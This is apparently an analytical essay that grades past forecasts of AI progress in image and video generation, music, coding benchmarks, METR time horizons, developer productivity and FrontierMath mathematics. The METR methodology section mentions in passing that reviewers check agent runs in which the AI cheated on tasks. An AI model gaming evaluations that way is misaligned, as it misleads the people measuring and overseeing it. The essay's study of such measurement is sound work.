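Neither group thought any of these outcomes more likely than not, but the experts gave each one at least twice the superforecasters' probability. The experts' advantage is real, but because all four outcomes depended on the same few advances in language models, it is much less certain than it would be if the outcomes were independent. In that case, the experts' forecasts would have made the full set about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' did, giving an observer who had trusted the groups equally overwhelming reason to prefer the experts on AI.

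In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score was only 55%, barely above what Minerva reached in summer 2022. Steinhardt thinks they had not taken Minerva into account, while the experts may have heard of it in time. The experts' final median for 2024 was 80%, close to Steinhardt's, but he suspected that they were overconfident about the extremes. His 95th percentile was 97.5%, compared with their 95%.

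A few people had information that public forecasters lacked. One participant in both the XPT and the Hypermind contest left the MMLU question unanswered because they had known GPT-4's score for months before OpenAI published it.

Over all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate XPT groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The experts had been more optimistic than the superforecasters about climate technology as well as AI, and their optimism about climate technology made their forecasts less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50 and an actual cost of $7.50. Members of the public were far less accurate than either group, scoring 1.82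 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual forecasters did not beat the no-change rule or the trend rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly, which suits both rules.

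After Minerva, the no-change rule would have predicted a MATH score of about 50% for 2024, far below the experts' median forecast of 80%. A straight line through the scores of 2021 and mid-2022 would have passed 100% before the end of 2024. Forecasters therefore had to decide how sharply progress would slow, and the rules' good overall record did not help them.

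## Image and video generation, 2021 to 2026

Few people published dated forecasts about AI-generated pictures. The 2016 survey of AI researchers included milestones for speech, songs and video, but none for drawing a picture from a written description, and no dated forecast of that ability from before 2021 is known. The best-documented forecast is a $100 bet that Scott Alexander made with one of his readers in 2022. He won it in 2025, although he had first expected image generators to be good enough within months.

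### How a program draws from a caption

In January 2021 OpenAI showed DALL-E, which produced small but recognisable pictures of things such as an avocado-shaped armchair. DALL-E 2 followed in April 2022 with much sharper pictures, and three other companies had announced rivals by August.

Most of these systems use diffusion. Engineers add random noise to a picture and train a neural network to predict the noise, as the OpenAI researcher Bill Peebles explains in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the noise the network predicts until a clean picture remains. A second network turns the caption into a list of numbers that guides every step.

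The second network in DALL-E 2 was CLIP, as Millière (2022) noted when discussing the system's failures at counting and relative position. CLIP had learned to match pictures with their captions, which mostly requires identifying the things present, because hardly any two training pictures show the same things in swapped roles. That probably explains why DALL-E 2, when asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, often put the lipstick on the astronaut.

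### Why critics expected the problem to last

Linguists call the missing skill compositionality, which means working out a phrase's meaning from its parts and how they fit together. In *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) tried 14 deliberately hard prompts and got at least one fully correct picture for only five.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of deep learning, gave the fullest argument that larger models would not fix this. In *Horse rides astronaut* he noted that Google's Imagen could draw an astronaut riding a horse but failed when asked for a horse riding an astronaut. A Google scientist then got the right picture by rewording the request. Marcus concluded that the system could draw the scene and that the problem was how it linked words to pictures. He argued that these systems represent a phrase as a string of words instead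 of a tree that shows which words modify which, and that they have no step for deriving the tree. He therefore saw no reason to expect them to be fully sensitive to syntax. The argument's weak point is that a network may learn to track such structure without engineers building it in.

In *My Bet*, Alexander argued from past experience. He gave a later version of GPT-3 nine prompts on which Marcus had shown the language model GPT-2 failing. It got five to seven right, depending on how strictly one marks. He also tried similar prompts, in case OpenAI had added the published answers. He guessed that within a year or two OpenAI would release a much bigger but otherwise similar DALL-E 3 that could solve these problems.

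### The bet

The reader, who used the name Vitor, thought the problem was "AI-complete", meaning that solving it would require solving AI in general. In June 2022 Alexander and Vitor made a three-year bet, with the loser paying $100. On 1 June 2025 they would give five prompts to the best image model they could access and generate ten pictures for each. Alexander would win if at least three of the prompts each produced a picture correct in every detail. Gwern would settle any disagreement.

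DALL-E 2 failed all five prompts at the time of the bet. The table shows how later systems did, with the judge of each round in brackets.

| Picture requested | Imagen, September 2022 (Surge AI) | DALL-E 3, January 2024 (Surge AI) | Imagen 3, December 2024 (Alexander) | GPT-4o, June 2025 (Gwern) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained glass: a woman in a library, on her shoulder a raven with a key in its mouth | no | no | no | yes |
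| Oil painting: a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Digital art: a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail | no | no | yes | yes |
| 3D render: an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick | no | no | no | yes |
| Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Total | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Alexander claimed victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. A Google employee had run the prompts through Imagen for him, replacing the people with robots because Google did not let Imagen draw humans. Alexander counted the cat, the llama and the basketball as correct. Google had announced Imagen in May, so on his reading a system that could win the bet already existed when he made it.

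Alexander's readers disputed his claim, and the data-labelling company Surge AI asked ten of its raters to judge each picture. Nine accepted the best cat picture. They split five to five on the llama, because its "bell" looked like a globe, and none thought the robot looked like a farmer. The company concluded that the bet should continue, and Alexander withdrew his claim.

Marcus (2022), in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, complained that five prompts were too few, that ten tries at each were too generous, and that Alexander had tried several models and announced the best result. The second complaint is strong, because a model that draws each scene correctly in only one attempt out of ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten, and so a 77% chance of winning the bet. Marcus preferred Winoground, a benchmark of 1,600 items on which systems match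 pictures to captions that use the same words in a different order. People scored about 90% on it, and no model did much better than chance. But Winoground tests matching, so a high score would not have shown whether a program could draw the scenes in Vitor's bet.

Prediction-market traders were also too optimistic. They gave a 62% chance that Surge AI would award Alexander the win by the end of 2023, but in January 2024 Surge AI ruled that neither DALL-E 3 nor Midjourney had done enough to win. In December 2024, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave Google's Imagen 3 four out of five, while Alexander later gave it three.

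GPT-4o's images settled the argument over Alexander's AI bet on 1 June 2025. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025) reports that the model drew all five scenes at the first attempt, although the bet allowed ten. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

Alexander's three-year deadline was about right, but his original guess of "a few months" was too early by two years or more. DALL-E 3 arrived when he had predicted but got only two of the five prompts right. Vitor's forecast that success would require solving AI in general was worse, since GPT-4o succeeded and few people would say it had done that.

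### What winning the bet settled

The bet doesn't show that scaling alone was enough. OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o's language model itself, so GPT-4o is not simply an enlarged DALL-E 2. The change could be seen as a new design, or as support for Alexander's 2022 guess that "a slightly better language model" would fix most of the errors. Either way, OpenAI is not known to have added the explicit grammatical trees that Marcus thought were missing.

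In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but denied that AI had mastered composition. He asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and the model failed four times in a row. He also suspected contamination, since the five prompts had been public for three years and companies could have trained on them. But GPT-4o correctly drew a scene he had invented, a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, which is evidence against contamination as the explanation for its success on short prompts.

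Alexander found the same limit when he asked GPT-4o for one picture combining the fox, the lipstick, the basketball, the raven, the key and a newspaper with a headline. It could not get the picture quite right. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, though he admitted he couldn't prove it. By 2025, then, the systems could match several properties to the right objects but still made mistakes with longer lists. Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. He offered Alexander another bet, which would have required them to define "easy".

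### Video clips and whole films

No prominent forecast from before 2024 is known to have put a date on short, realistic video clips. OpenAI showed its Sora model in February 2024 and later compared it to GPT-1, its first and very limited language model. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) introduced Sora 2, which added matching speech and sound effects. By November 2026 sound was standard and clips usually lasted 15 to 30 seconds, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026). *Sand.ai发布新一代视频生成模型MAGI-2* (罗, 2026) reports that MAGI-2, from the Chinese company Sand.ai, took first place that month in a ranking based on viewers' blind votes and makes 30 seconds of high-definition video at once. Such rankings measure which clips viewers prefer, so a clip can win while still getting the request wrong.

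Forecasts about whole films are easier to find. Manifold's *will an AI be able to generate a full high-quality movie* is about early 2028 and gives the example of a 120-minute crossover between *Star Trek* and *Star Wars*. The film should be roughly comparable to a big-budget studio production, and the system need not be public. Traders gave this a 38% chance in May 2025 and 26% in April 2026. A companion question, *will an AI be able to generate a full low-quality movie*, requires only a film about as good as *The Room*, a famously bad drama from 2003. Traders gave that a 68% chance in September 2024.

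The forecast chance of a high-quality film fell even though clips were getting better, partly because the deadline was eleven months closer. OpenAI had also announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora, and some traders sold in response. As with *Angry Birds*, forecasters had to guess both how hard the task was and how much effort companies would put into it.

One trader, apparently an AI agent, estimated a 12–15% probability and argued that going from a one-minute clip to a two-hour film is more than a matter of scale. Clip length is probably a smaller problem than consistency. Most shots in modern films last only a few seconds, so a film-maker can join short clips if the characters, rooms and story stay consistent from one to the next.

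*Can an LLM make a feature length movie on its own* (2026) describes a hobbyist's attempt to have AI agents adapt William Hope Hodgson's novel *The House on the Borderland*. Claude Fable 5 ran the project and directed eleven other models. The film lasts 1 hour 48 minutes, and its maker calls it a failure. The video models confused left and right, gave lines to the wrong character and dropped actions from busy scenes. Telling them to leave something out rarely worked. Several of these errors resemble the fox-and-lipstick problem, in which image models attached details to the wrong subject, but in video they also involve the order and timing of events. The agents also planned badly, and their first storyboard ran to only 49 minutes. The film used only 849 of the 6,358 clips generated, and generating all 6,358 would have cost about $5,100 at July 2026 prices. The maker expects these problems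 to be gone by the end of 2027, just before the Manifold question resolves.

AI-generated features have reached cinemas, but people made them shot by shot. China's *Sanxingdui*, released in October 2026, took over two years and more than 1.2 million preliminary images to make (Chen, *China’s first fully AI-generated feature film to hit cinemas on Friday*, 2026). gen-ai.news' *China’s First Fully AI-Generated Film is Crashing and Burning* (2026) reports that it sold poorly despite 10,000 screenings on its first day. About 31 people made *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, which opened in Los Angeles on 4 December. Every image in it is AI-made, according to Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026). Neither film would count on Manifold, where the AI has to make the film from a prompt.

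### Songs, voices and new camera angles

The researchers' surveys included four milestones on generating sound and video. The medians are those that Alexander lists.

| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Met by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a filmed scene from a new camera angle | 2026 | 2027 | yes, in 2021 |
| Read a passage aloud indistinguishably from a person | 2026 | 2027 | probably, for short passages |
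| Compose a song indistinguishable from one by Taylor Swift | 2026 | 2027 | disputable, with no decisive blind test known |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2026 | 2029 | disputable |

The nearest known candidate for the last milestone is "Rubberz", by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin. It is apparently the first AI-generated song to enter the Billboard Hot 100, according to Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Seemingly Confirmed As AI-Generated By Treblo Exec* (2026). State of AI Report's *The Next AI Backlash Will Be Cultural* lists an earlier prediction that an AI song would reach the Hot 100's top ten or Spotify's top hits of 2024. If the first AI-generated song entered the Hot 100 in 2026, that prediction was about two years too early.

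Chart positions may soon become a weaker measure of capability. *Major labels call for AI slop songs to be banned* (Tate, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the major record labels called for charts around the world to exclude AI songs. If the charts agree, a forecast that an AI song will reach a certain position could fail because of the rule change. Forecasters could instead predict a song "good enough" to chart, but someone would then have to judge whether a song met that standard.

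### A judge or an answer key

Alexander's bet was harder to game than most benchmarks. A laboratory can raise a benchmark score by training on similar problems, and it has a commercial reason to do so, but it would gain little from training a model to produce the five unusual pictures in one blogger's bet. A person also had to look at each picture, so one that looked wrong could not pass just because it met a formula.

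Relying on human judgement also made the outcome much easier to dispute. Alexander first dated his win to September 2022, but the agreed judge, using the same five prompts, did not confirm a win until mid-2025. Forecasters argued about whether systems could run code on the MATH benchmark, but they did not have to argue about whether an object in a picture was a globe or a bell. Vitor and Alexander could have avoided some of the trouble by sealing a second set of prompts in 2022 and having strangers rate the pictures in 2025. This would also have answered Marcus's objection about contamination.

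## Coding, from Codex to autonomous software work

A computer can check code by running tests, so people seldom dispute whether an AI has solved a coding problem. This makes forecasts of coding scores easy to make and settle, and those for 2025 were fairly accurate. Forecasters did worse at predicting how much AI helps professional programmers, which matters more to most people.

### From HumanEval to SWE-bench

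In 2021 OpenAI released Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained further on public code, and HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 problems that each ask for a short Python function. An answer counts as correct if it passes a set of tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems on the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex solved about 70% at least once. If all the problems had been equally hard, Codex would almost certainly have solved every one within 100 attempts, so it could hardly ever solve the other 30%.

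No prominent forecast of HumanEval scores is known. The closest is the 2016 survey's forecast of when AI would write simple Python programs. AI met that milestone in 2021, several years before the survey's median date.

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is much closer to real work. Its 2,294 problems come from bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects. The AI receives a report and the project's whole codebase, and has to edit the right files so that the project's own tests pass. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that software developers had checked for unclear instructions and unfair tests.

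| Measure | Early result | Later result | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 28.8% (2021) | over 90% (2024) | saturated |
| SWE-bench | about 2% (2023) | – | mostly replaced by newer versions |
| SWE-bench Verified | 33% (August 2024) | 80.9% (end of 2025) | close to saturation |
| METR's 50% time horizon | 2 seconds (GPT-2, 2019) | about 5 hours (end of 2025) | about a working week |

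OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in early 2026. It had found faulty tests in many of the problems its models failed, and signs that some of the answers were in models' training data.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's time horizon has no maximum score, which is its main attraction for forecasters. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

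1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and security to do each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to use an expert's estimate.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

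The curve gives the probability of success as *p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5, which makes *b* about 0.8. The same curve would put GPT-5's 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, but the calculation shows that a model with a two-hour 50% horizon is far from doing two-hour tasks reliably.

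The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR likens the people it times to new hires or freelancers, and someone who already knew the project would often be quicker.

According to emptysqua.re, METR's original paper found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since GPT-2. Growth then sped up. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports 3.6 months, or about 110 days, from METR's November update.

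However, multiplying the time horizon by a given factor is harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the best models at roughly 4 minutes in early 2024 and 15 to 30 minutes by the end of that year, so some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 may have come from passing through this easier range, though that can't explain the fast growth since then.

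The trend is also more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human task times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A consistent error in those times as large as the normal spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

By February 2026, AI had nearly saturated even METR's enlarged set of tasks, according to METR (2026), which later warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) used much longer tasks, but most of the human times for these are estimates, so the "working week" in the table is a rough figure.

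### Forecasts of the time horizon

Some forecasts of the horizon have been too high and others too low. In early 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought very fast progress was plausible, with the 50% horizon perhaps reaching eight hours by that August. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) acknowledged that this had not happened. GPT-5's horizon was little more than two hours, and no model with a measured horizon passed eight hours until Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

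Ajeya Cotra made a forecast in January 2026, when the record was about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, because growth might have sped up, and gave 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December.

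Assuming a 40-hour working week, METR's November figure is almost exactly at her original 80th percentile. Her first forecast was too low but reasonable, and her correction may have gone too far. Both judgements are tentative because the new tasks differ from those she was forecasting.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The publisher AI Digest ran the largest public test of one-year coding forecasts. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the survey, which was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents. Respondents forecast the best score on each benchmark at the end of 2025, giving a median and an optional 80% interval. Epoch AI found that 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030, far earlier than the researchers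 in Grace's surveys expected.

Besides SWE-bench Verified and the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, the survey covered three tests:

- Cybench has 40 problems from professional hacking competitions. The first human team to solve each took between 2 minutes and 25 hours.
- OSWorld has 369 everyday computer tasks, such as updating a spreadsheet from pictures of receipts. Computer science students completed 72.4% of them.
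- RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that 0 is the starting code and 1 is an expert's reference solution.

| Benchmark | Best score given to respondents | Median forecast | Result | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.55 too high |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.03 too low |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.57 too low |
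| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | – |

The RE-Bench forecast was nearly exact, though the result comes from one model on five of the seven problems. The errors on SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld were about the same size in log-odds, but in opposite directions.

The forecasts were far off only on Cybench. Epoch AI identified two likely causes from the few dozen written explanations. Many respondents relied on a general sense that the problems were hard instead of extending the trend in scores. Many also expected companies not to publicize high scores, since a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

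A third cause was that the organisers set the starting point too low. They gave 35% as the best score so far, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a gain of 1.11 in log-odds over the year. The same gain from 45% gives a forecast of 71%, which would have cut the 20-point error by nearly half.

OpenAI announced a score of 71.7% for its o3 model while the survey was open. This may also have pushed the SWE-bench Verified forecast too high, since several respondents reasoned from that score. The organisers later excluded it because it counted the best of five attempts, and an engineer fixing a real bug can't try five answers against a hidden test. The best eligible score was about 62%.

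Respondents' uncertainty was about right. Their 80% intervals contained the result 87% of the time for SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, and 70% for Cybench. But only about a third of respondents gave intervals, and they were probably more careful than the rest.

Forecasters with bolder views of AI made different mistakes. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the project's staff forecast Cybench results especially well. One of them was least accurate on SWE-bench Verified and the other two on RE-Bench, in each case because they predicted too high a score.

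### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* contained dozens of checkable statements about 2025, which its writers graded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026). They compared how fast each quantity had moved with the pace in the scenario, where 1 means exactly on schedule. Their overall estimate was about 0.65 in February, and they raised it to about 0.75 in July with more data. Progress that the scenario expected to take 13 months would take 20 months at the first rate and about 17 at the second.

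These averages combine very different results:

- The scenario had SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. The 72% was apparently o3's best-of-five result again. A commenter on tdo's page put the real record at about 64% when the scenario came out.
- OpenAI's annual revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.
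- The 80% time horizon grew at 0.66 of the pace on the graph published with the scenario. That graph contained an error, and against the curve the group had meant to draw, the pace was 1.04.

The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo first grouped related predictions, which gave 0.58 to 0.66. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. They were grading their own predictions, but they published the full list and chose the less flattering method. Although their scenario overestimated the speed of progress, it was still closer to events than most forecasts of the period, which underestimated it.

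### LEAP's coding forecasts

LEAP began in June 2025, about half a year after the AI Digest survey, and is due to run until 2028. Murphy and colleagues found little difference between the forecasts of LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists.

The experts, the superforecasters and the public all expected too little progress in coding. Todd, who took part, forecast that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult problems from programming contests, would be 23% by the end of 2026. His forecast was well above the average in every group, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most panelists also expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and AI reached that in April. Todd forecast six hours, which he considered on track in October.

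He says his forecasts were too low partly because he was unsure which trend to extend. In 2025 nobody knew whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the fast and slow trends, and the fast one continued. AI Digest's respondents, who expected human-level AI sooner, had been much closer on similar questions, though they were forecasting only one year ahead and on different tests.

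### Amodei's 90%

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. The six-month deadline passed in September 2025.

The forecast was wrong for the software industry as a whole. Google, which had good coding models of its own, put its share at well over 30% in spring 2025. Five months after the deadline, METR (2026) cited an estimate that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote about 4% of commits (saved batches of changes) on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site. The estimate leaves out rival tools and code that people paste in from a chatbot, but those could hardly make up the difference.

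Amodei's forecast was nearly right for Anthropic itself. In October 2025 he said that AI was writing 90% of the code on many of the company's teams. That is his own account, and it doesn't cover the whole company, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. He misjudged how quickly everyone else would reach the same point. Todd suggests a rough correction for forecasts by company leaders: read "in six months" as "in six to 18 months". Even 18 months after Amodei's forecast, no known measure put the industry's share near 90%.

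The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of its usefulness, because an engineer may spend longer specifying and checking a function than it would have taken to write it by hand.

### METR's trial with working developers

The best experiment on whether AI saves programmers time gave a result that almost nobody had forecast. For METR's trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, most of them an hour or two long, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

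| Source of the estimate | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists, beforehand | 39% shorter |
| Machine-learning experts, beforehand | 38% shorter |
| The developers, beforehand | 24% shorter |
| The developers, afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Measured | 19% longer |

For a task that took an hour without AI, the developers expected to need 46 minutes with it but needed 71. Afterwards, they still believed it had taken them 48. The 95% interval for the slowdown was 2% to 39%, so the true effect could have been small, but the speedup everyone had predicted was very unlikely.

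An earlier trial had the opposite result. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) reported that programmers using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on Codex, took 56% less time to write a small web server from scratch than those without it. That task was short, self-contained and new to everyone, whereas METR's developers worked on large codebases that they knew better than any AI did, and had to meet their projects' standards. A forecast of METR's result based on the earlier trial would have been reasonable but badly wrong.

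METR started a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on over 800 tasks. AI shortened tasks by an estimated 18% for the original developers (with an interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and 4% for the new ones (from 15% shorter to 9% longer), but both intervals include no effect.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because some developers were reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to join the study because they would have had to do half their work without it, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to report their time.

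*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for larger gains within the same data. The estimated gain was 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help a lot, and 25% for the developer who gained most. Gains could still be large on the tasks that developers held back from the experiment, but it can't measure those.

Surveys suggest much larger benefits. In May 2026, workers surveyed by METR (2026) reported a median speed-up of three times and said AI had raised the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times. They estimated the gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times. The trial in which developers felt faster but were actually slower was under way at that time. METR's own staff, who knew the trial's result, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

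### Test scores and real work

AI agents have become much more useful to programmers since early 2025, but their test scores have also risen quickly, so the gap between those scores and their performance on real work has not clearly narrowed. One cause of the gap, apparent for years, is that a fix succeeds on a benchmark if it passes the tests, while maintainers also care whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected about half the SWE-bench fixes that had passed.

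The most recent figures come from inside OpenAI. In autumn 2025 the company set a goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that it had met this goal. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November the company published results for agents on its employees' real tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help and failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs OpenAI's models. Both results can be true, since a system that can do some three-day tasks may still fail half of the three-hour ones. A forecaster who had predicted an "automated intern" would count the announcement as a success,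 but the task results would matter more to a manager deciding whether to hire an intern.

A 46% success rate on OpenAI's real tasks implies a 50% horizon of roughly two to four hours. METR puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week on tasks a computer can check, which is 10 to 20 times as long. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks differ in other ways besides messiness.

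Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even larger gap at 80% success. He estimates the horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, and benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times higher. By his figures, the gap roughly tripled between June and the autumn. But he had to infer the benchmark horizons from the models' scores on other tests, and 80% is a demanding standard for real requests. If a fifth of employees' tasks are impossible as described, a system would have to complete all the others to reach it. The widening is better supported than the exact ratios, but it rests on only a few months of data.

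The gap might be smaller at Anthropic, since METR estimated that the company's overall progress had doubled in speed. But Anthropic has published less about its agents' work, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Models are further behind on work that no automatic test can grade. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for its researchers to use. METR had rated such attempts "clearly below the bar" a year earlier and now rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", but its staff found none of the designs useful.

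## Research mathematics and open problems, 2024 to 2026

Forecasts for research-level mathematics were almost exactly right for 2025 and far too low for 2026. At the end of 2025, the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems with known answers, was within one percentage point of a median forecast made about a year earlier. In 2026, AI saturated that benchmark and settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which few people had expected before 2030.

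### FrontierMath

MATH was nearly saturated by late 2024, so Epoch AI worked with more than 70 mathematicians to write a harder benchmark, FrontierMath. It has hundreds of problems from across modern mathematics. A typical one takes a mathematician with a doctorate hours or days, according to Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills*. None of the problems had been published before, so models could not have trained on the answers. Each has a definite answer that a program can check, which makes scoring easy. However, a model can get full marks with faulty reasoning, and the benchmark doesn't test whether it can write a proof.

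Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, reviewed some of the problems in November 2024 and called them "extremely challenging". He thought that in the near term only a specialist could solve them, or perhaps a graduate student in a related field working with AI and algebra software. He was vague about how long "the near term" was, but the first scores supported his view. eWeek reported that six leading models scored 2% at most, even though they could write and run Python code.

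Weeks later, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 24% on the benchmark. *Thinking Machines* (2025) describes the dispute that followed when it emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to nearly all the problems and solutions. Epoch AI had withheld only 50. Both organisations said that a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on the rest. The score may also have overstated what the released model could do. In Epoch AI's rankings from September 2025, cited in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), o3 ranked fifth and GPT-5 led with only 24.8%.

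The best score then rose to 40.7% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

| Forecaster | When asked | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest respondents | winter 2024–25 | 40% at the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| Manifold traders | July 2025 | 2026 is the likeliest year for a score of 80% | 2026 |
| Todd | August 2025 | 32% at the end of 2026 | 94% by September |
| LEAP's public panel | 2025 | 50% in 2030 | passed in 2026 |
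| LEAP's experts | 2025 | 75% in 2030 | passed in 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about AI progress than most of the LEAP panel, but his forecast for the end of 2026 was lower than the AI Digest median for the end of 2025. AI had passed Todd's forecast by the end of 2025. Murphy and colleagues found that only 23% of LEAP's experts had a median forecast of 90% or more for 2030. Traders in a small market, *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath*, did best over the longer period. They put the chance of reaching 80% by the end of 2026 at about 57%.

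Extending the trend would have helped only a forecaster who chose the right starting point. Going from 2% in November 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025 is a gain of 3.5 in log-odds, and repeating that gain gives 96% for the end of 2026. Going from o3's 24% to 40.7% is a gain of only 0.8, and repeating it gives 60%. Both projections are reconstructions, and nobody at the end of 2025 could be sure whether o3's early score should count. Todd says he had not fully appreciated how large a gain of a few percentage points near zero is in log-odds.

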